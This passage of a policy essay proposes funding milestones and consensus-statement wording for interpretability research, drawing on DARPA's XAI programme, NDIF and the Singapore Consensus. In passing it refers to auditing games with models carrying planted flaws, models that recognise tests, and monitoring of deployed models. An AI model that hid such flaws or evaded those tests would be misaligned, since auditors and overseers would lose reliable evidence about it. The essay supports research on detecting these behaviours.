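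Some of the programme's work was an early form of mechanistic interpretability. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes one of its techniques, network dissection, which matches the internal layers of an image model to concepts people recognise. Researchers show the model pictures in which people have outlined objects such as lamps, and measure how much the area where a unit responds overlaps with each outline. The programme also made the subject better known. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an earlier review's finding that the term XAI became popular among researchers after DARPA published its paper on the programme.

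In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues looked back on their own project in the programme. They found that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and couldn't usefully be explained. Causal models gave rich explanations, but the team had trouble presenting them. People also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked, and often kept them. This is one contractor's experience, but it suggests that funders should test whether explanations improve people's predictions, rather than whether people like them.

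The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and funded by the National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect or change the activations remotely. A small group can then study a model that it couldn't afford to run itself. NDIF can't offer the same access to commercial models because it doesn't have their weights.

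NDIF is newer than DARPA's programme and has a shorter record. Counts of users and papers can show that researchers want the service, but not that it has improved safety research. If NDIF has more qualified applicants than it can serve, its funders could choose among them by lottery and later compare what the winners and losers achieved. That would give the next government that considers copying NDIF much better evidence for its decision.

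### Milestones for a sceptical finance ministry

Britain's £600 million package of October 2026 shows that a largely economic argument can persuade a finance ministry to spend on security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that the country can benefit fully from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses withstand new threats, and that better security encourages investors. None of the spending lines that CNA lists mentions interpretability, though the AI Security Institute could spend some of its share on it.

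A ministry that accepts this reasoning could still ask for evidence that interpretability improves security. Google DeepMind's team already judges its progress by empirical results, and a funder could judge the research it funds the same way. The table divides an illustrative $60 million over five years into four stages. The ministry would release the money for each later stage only after the previous one had met its milestone.

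| Stage | Money | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tests | $6M | An independent team prepares 100 flawed models and 200 clean ones that no funded group has seen |
| Verify explanations | $10M | In a blind trial, judges accept at least 90% of true explanations and at most 10% of false ones |
| Compare with black-box testing | $14M | White-box teams find at least 60 of the 100 flaws, with no more than four false alarms, and find some that equally funded black-box teams miss |
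| Study commercial models | $30M | Outside teams find confirmed problems that lead developers to change a model, a safeguard or a release date |

The third milestone makes Anthropic's 2027 goal testable. If a team finds 60 of 100 flaws, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 50% to 69%, so it probably finds most flaws of that kind. Four false alarms among 200 clean models would support a false-alarm rate below 5%. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would pass that part of the test about 95% of the time. The result would apply to commercial models only if the test flaws resembled real ones, which is why half the money depends on the comparison but the programme continues after it.

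Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of working, and the ministry expects the first two milestones to stop 80% of programmes that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. It would then avoid wasting the remaining $44 million in 56% of cases, an average saving of about $25 million. However, the chance of success would fall from 30% to 27%, and groups could lose time waiting for a decision. The ministry could reduce the delay by paying salaries during the assessment.

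These milestones would be too strict for ambitious reverse engineering, whose current methods score zero on the field's own hardest tests. A ministry that still wants to fund it could reserve, say, 10% of each stage's funding. Before each experiment, researchers would have to publish a prediction of how the model will respond to an intervention, and other teams would repeat a random selection of the experiments. If most of the predictions failed, the ministry could move the reserved money to black-box testing.

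## How international bodies could word a consensus statement

A ministry that wanted other countries to share the cost of such a programme would need wording that researchers and officials in each country could accept, and some of that wording already exists.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 and again on 18–19 May 2026, Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

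The writers based their draft on recent research agendas and on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit. They sent the draft to a 14-person steering committee and to everyone at the meeting, then revised it several times after written and in-person comments. Their account of the process mentions no vote or signatures. Contributors speak only for themselves, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

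The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research. People who disagree about regulation can therefore still contribute, but the document says little about who should pay. Casper and Mindermann call for faster public and private investment without specifying how much or who should provide it.

Casper and Mindermann justify cooperation between rivals by pointing to "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share at little risk to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information, because an accident hurts the whole industry. Their examples for AI include risk thresholds, incident reporting and filters that keep abuse material out of training data, but not interpretability, though the label would fit parts of the field. A shared collection of flawed models for testing auditors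 gives no company much of an advantage, whereas a discovery about how models learn efficiently might. A new statement could list test cases and published miss rates as areas of mutual interest without asking companies to share everything they learn about their models.

### How the wording on interpretability has changed

Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had been more confident about what mechanistic methods offer. The table compares the two editions' interpretability sections.

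| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Interpretability" | "Understanding system behavior and cognition" |
| What mechanistic methods offer | They "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition" | They could help people discover safety-related properties |
| Use by developers | Described mostly as a possibility | Some developers use them in alignment evaluations and to monitor running models |
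| Goal for research | Scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines | Finding out whether and how new techniques have practical advantages |
| Other work in the section | Attributing behaviour to inputs or training data, chains of thought, models' goals | Cognitive science of models, including research on personas |

Over a year, the writers gained examples of real use but became less sure that the methods were worth using. They also dropped a suggestion that sufficiently thorough mechanistic interpretability could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

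Both editions list Fazl Barez, first author of the survey of the field, and Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the essay that called the mechanistic quest misguided. The 2026 wording may be about as much as contributors with such different views can agree on, and both enthusiasts and sceptics could quote from it. A short summary at the top of the section lists as an advantage that the techniques offer "unique ways" to identify and address deception. The next entry lists as a challenge that it is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value mechanistic interpretability techniques offer".

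Few ministers will read past the executive summary and the note for policymakers, and neither mentions interpretability. The note covers seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. On loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, chains of thought that people can read, and checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Interpretability researchers hope to help with all three. The omission is defensible, because policymakers need to know which problems to solve more than which technique to use. But anyone who wants a government to fund interpretability can't rely on the summary to make the case.

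The International AI Safety Report has taken a similar line. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reported that researchers had produced thousands of papers on the inner workings of models, but still debated whether the techniques could help with rigorous assessments. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found it unclear whether the methods would be useful enough to substantially inform training and testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 example practices for analysing and evaluating risk. Interpretability isn't among them, though the report discusses technical safeguards separately.

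Most of the evidence from auditing games and real safety assessments has appeared since the interim report. Yet the wording has only changed from "debated" in that report to "unclear" in the 2025 edition and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. A reader can't tell whether "unclear" means that nobody has looked, that the studies conflict, or that the methods work only under certain conditions.

### Who could issue a statement, and with what force

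World leaders mandated the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, notes that the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The writing team decided the content and made no specific policy recommendations. The published list of countries on the advisory panel includes China but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

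The UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio and colleagues expect the panel to cover broader concerns than their own report, which focuses on risks from the most capable systems.

The network of national AI safety institutes first met in November 2024 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It isn't based on a treaty, but its members can run the same test in several countries and decide how to spend their own budgets. Member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can adopt a Recommendation, as they did with the OECD AI Principles in 2019. A Recommendation isn't legally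 binding, but governments that adopt one are expected to try to follow it.

| Body | Who decides the text | Can it report a finding? | Can it ask for money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore meeting | Writers, after comments from contributors | Yes | It can name research priorities, but nobody has to act on them |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writing team | Yes | No, because it makes no policy recommendations |
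| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yes | No, because it must not prescribe policy |
| Network of safety institutes | Member institutes | Yes, especially from joint tests | It can coordinate its members' research but can't bind their governments |
| OECD Council | Member governments | It can endorse other people's findings | Yes, in a Recommendation |

None of these bodies can compel a company or a finance ministry to pay. The bodies best placed to assess the science have agreed not to make requests, and the governments in the OECD Council, which can make them, don't review the evidence themselves. To carry both scientific authority and political weight, a statement therefore probably needs two parts, each from a different body.

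Readers can easily mistake hosting a document for endorsing it. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website by officials from Singapore, praises the Consensus as a shared research roadmap that fits the OECD's principles. The article carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's official views, so a campaigner would be wrong to cite it as OECD support for the Consensus.

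### Whether earlier appeals moved money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk, who signed it, gave the institute $10 million within days. By July the institute had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million. This is the clearest success, but the letter may have mattered less than having a willing donor and an organisation ready to make grants.

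In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists made the best-known call for a fixed share, asking large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England made a similar request that month. No leading developer has announced that it met the target. Half of the 14 people on Singapore's 2026 steering committee had signed the October appeal, but the document they oversaw contains no share. Apparently a larger and more varied group can agree that investment should grow without agreeing on the amount.

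In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When the team broke up in May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the new total. Anyone who asks for a share therefore has to specify which total it is a share of and when that total is measured.

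Other statements have come with funding or a specific project. When the network of safety institutes first met, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which had a named chair, a host government and a secretariat. The statements may not have caused the spending, since governments often decide on funding first and then write the announcement to fit.

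The Singapore Consensus has a weaker record so far. In the 2025 edition, Tegmark and colleagues asked for accelerated investment. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced safety efforts. The first edition may have had some influence on interpretability funding. Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences was a contributor, and in 2026 the foundation requested proposals for tools that outperform methods that lack access to a model's weights. This resembles the Consensus's goal of beating black-box baselines. But Schmidt Sciences had also funded the 2025 review of open problems, so it may have set this condition independently of the Consensus.

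The statement also drew on existing agendas, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute. If the institute later funds work on the list, it may just be following its earlier plans. To measure the statement's effect, someone would have to record funders' spending plans before it was published and compare them with actual spending afterwards.

### Writing something that can be wrong

These cases suggest that a request should name a payer who has been consulted beforehand. If a statement asks governments to "support interpretability research", a ministry that already pays for one doctoral student can say it complies. If the statement asks the members of the safety-institute network to commit $30 million between them by a certain date, everyone can see whether they did. A sum is easier to check than a share, but inflation and the growth of the industry make it less adequate over time, so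 the statement should also say when to revise the sum.

A consensus statement could ask for more than money. Casper and Mindermann want policymakers to set up more transparency and reporting by leading developers, which would give researchers evidence they can't buy. Interpretability researchers outside the companies have a similar problem with commercial models, so a statement might do more good by asking companies for access to activations than by asking ministries for more grants.

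Findings and requests belong in separate sentences. A contributor may accept that a probe caught a problem that other methods missed, but still think the next $30 million should go to biosecurity. If one sentence combines the finding with the request, that contributor has to reject both. The writers can then either lose the contributor or weaken the sentence until it no longer contains a request.

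The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a useful system for wording findings. Its authors rate the evidence for a claim as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, and combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Low confidence means the support is weak, not that the claim is probably false. Authors use a separate scale for probabilities, but only when they can estimate one. On that scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

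For interpretability, this approach would replace a word like "unclear" with more informative terms. Only a few controlled studies compare white-box and black-box auditing, and their results conflict. The evidence that white-box methods are generally better at finding flaws is therefore limited, and agreement is low. Nobody yet has enough data to call that claim "likely" in the IPCC's sense.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it difficult for them to dismiss the results later but also lets them remove things they dislike. In the 2014 summary on mitigation, they cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, though the figures stayed in the full report. For a statement on interpretability, governments could approve the requests line by line and leave the findings to the scientists.

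Writers can collect the scientists' views with the Delphi method, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a series of questionnaires for reaching consensus in a panel of experts. People usually answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that white-box auditors would beat black-box auditors in a fair trial. Their estimates are 10%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 90% in the first round, and 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 65% in the second. The median is 60% both times, but the range falls from 80 points to 15. The narrower range is progress if the experts learned something from each other's reasons, but it hides a disagreement that funders should know about if they only moved towards the middle. The statement should include the estimates from both rounds and the reasons people gave for changing their minds.

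A consensus statement's account of dissent is most useful when it includes numbers. If 40 of 100 contributors answer a question and 36 agree, "90% agreed" is true of those who answered, but only 36% of the group is known to agree. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the priorities. They don't say which rankings were disputed or by how many people, so a funder can't tell whether interpretability was controversial.

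Writers also have to define "interpretability". If it includes studying behaviour, almost everyone can agree that AI safety needs it, because nobody proposes releasing a model without observing what it does. A statement about studying models' internals should therefore specify "methods that use weights or activations".

Writers can catch vagueness by asking what would make each claim false, or what would count as refusing each request. If there is no answer, agreeing to the sentence doesn't mean much. Some vague sentences are still worth keeping, because sometimes people agree only on a general direction, and stating that openly can keep them talking. The Consensus was meant to start such conversations as well as to guide research. But a general direction shouldn't be presented as if it settled how much to spend and on what.

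A finding also needs a review date. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to harm. A review date makes it easier to act early, because people can sign a statement without having to defend it forever. Twelve months is reasonable for a finding about current methods, since the Consensus changed its assessment in about that time.

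### One claim at three strengths

The strongest version of the claim might read:

> The safe use of highly capable AI systems requires methods that use their weights or activations.

To support it, researchers would have to show that nothing else could make such systems safe enough. The best argument for it is that limited behavioural tests can't prove that a model has no hidden harmful mechanism. But people may not need that proof, because they might keep risks acceptable by restricting what a model can do and checking its actions. Casper and Mindermann list other possibilities, including formal verification and a non-agentic AI system that blocks proposed actions it estimates to be unsafe, though they say formal methods aren't practical for the most advanced systems yet. Nobody has shown that these alternatives are enough or ruled them out.

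Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding directly makes systems safer "largely untested", and they see mechanistic interpretability as one part of a layered defence. On the IPCC's scale, the claim that interpretability is necessary for safety has limited evidence and low agreement, so it deserves low confidence at most.

Some researchers who aim for complete reverse engineering could sign, as individuals, a statement that interpretability is necessary for safety. Hendrycks presumably wouldn't, and neither would Neel Nanda, who regards interpretability as one layer among several. A company with a strong interpretability team might be tempted, since the claim makes its speciality sound indispensable. But anyone who signs should also accept that developers can't yet show that any highly capable system is safe, because current interpretability methods can't give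 reliable assurance about a whole model. Few governments or companies would endorse that conclusion.

A narrower sentence is easier to defend: "Passing a limited set of behavioural tests does not prove that a model has no hidden harmful mechanism." This follows from the tests' limited coverage, and most sceptics could accept it. It doesn't imply that interpretability can provide that proof.

The middle version concerns what has happened so far:

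> Methods that use a model's weights or activations have sometimes produced safety-relevant evidence that the black-box methods tried alongside them did not.

One good example is enough to make this statement true. Anthropic's repeat of its auditing game and its steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 both qualify, though the company was studying its own models each time. In AuditBench, black-box tools found far more of the planted behaviours. The evidence is therefore between limited and medium. But sceptics and enthusiasts can agree that such cases exist, so medium confidence seems fair.

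The sentence needs the words "tried alongside them" because it would otherwise imply that no black-box method could have found the same thing, which no experiment has shown. The white-box advantage in Anthropic's game disappeared when the agents could search the relevant training documents. The statement should add that nobody knows how often such cases occur outside experiments, or readers may take "some" to mean "many".

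Most contributors to the Singapore Consensus could probably sign this version, since they could agree that a method provides new evidence and still doubt that it is worth its cost. The International AI Safety Report could include it and the UN panel could publish it, because it makes no recommendations. The safety institutes could publish it too, and would be more persuasive if they first repeated one of the experiments on an open model.

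The most cautious version is a request:

> Funders should pay for independent tests of whether these methods find serious flaws that equally funded black-box methods miss.

A request doesn't get a confidence rating, but it depends on the factual claim that the question is still open, which has strong support. Casper and Mindermann say the principal goal of safety-focused mechanistic research is to find out whether new techniques offer practical advantages, and Barez and colleagues count safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing open problems.

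The tests in the first three stages of the programme proposed earlier would cost $30 million. Suppose the results lead funders to move a fifth of the field's identifiable money, estimated earlier at $60 million to $156 million a year, to work where each dollar does twice as much good. The gain would be worth $12 million to $31 million a year, which would cover the cost of the tests in one to two and a half years. The tests would have little value if funders ignored the results, so the statement should ask funders to say in advance what they would do after a good result and after a bad one.

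Sceptics have good reason to sign because they expect the tests to support them. Pragmatists already want such comparisons. Ambitious researchers may again object to practical tests of unfinished methods, but a sentence limiting any conclusion to the methods tested would answer much of that objection. Some safety advocates may worry that companies will use the tests as an excuse to wait. Casper and Mindermann point out that developers could have prevented some recent incidents with known methods, and that research alone won't fix weak incentives. The statement should therefore make clear that nobody should delay existing safeguards to wait for the results.

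So the version that researchers could most easily agree on is the one that the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can't issue, because it asks somebody to do something. One solution is to let a scientific body publish the finding and a group of governments or safety institutes attach the request. The combined text could read:

> The scientific body finds, with medium confidence, that methods using an AI model's weights or activations (white-box methods) have in some cases produced safety-relevant evidence that the black-box methods tried alongside them did not. In other tests, black-box methods did better. The body does not know how often either happens with flaws that nobody planted. An annex gives the number of contributors who agreed, disagreed or did not answer, with the reasons of those who disagreed. We, the undersigned institutes, will together commit $30 million by 30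 June 2027 to independent tests on flawed and clean models that the competing teams have not seen. White-box and black-box teams will receive equal budgets. We ask AI developers to contribute earlier versions of their models with known flaws. Nobody should delay existing safeguards during the tests. The scientific body will revise its finding every 12 months, and we will publish all results, including failures, by the end of 2029. Before testing begins, each of us will state which results would lead us to spend more on white-box methods and which less.

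The institutes would need their governments' approval to sign, and some would probably ask for a smaller sum or a later date. Those changes would weaken the statement less than replacing the sum with a promise of "increased support".
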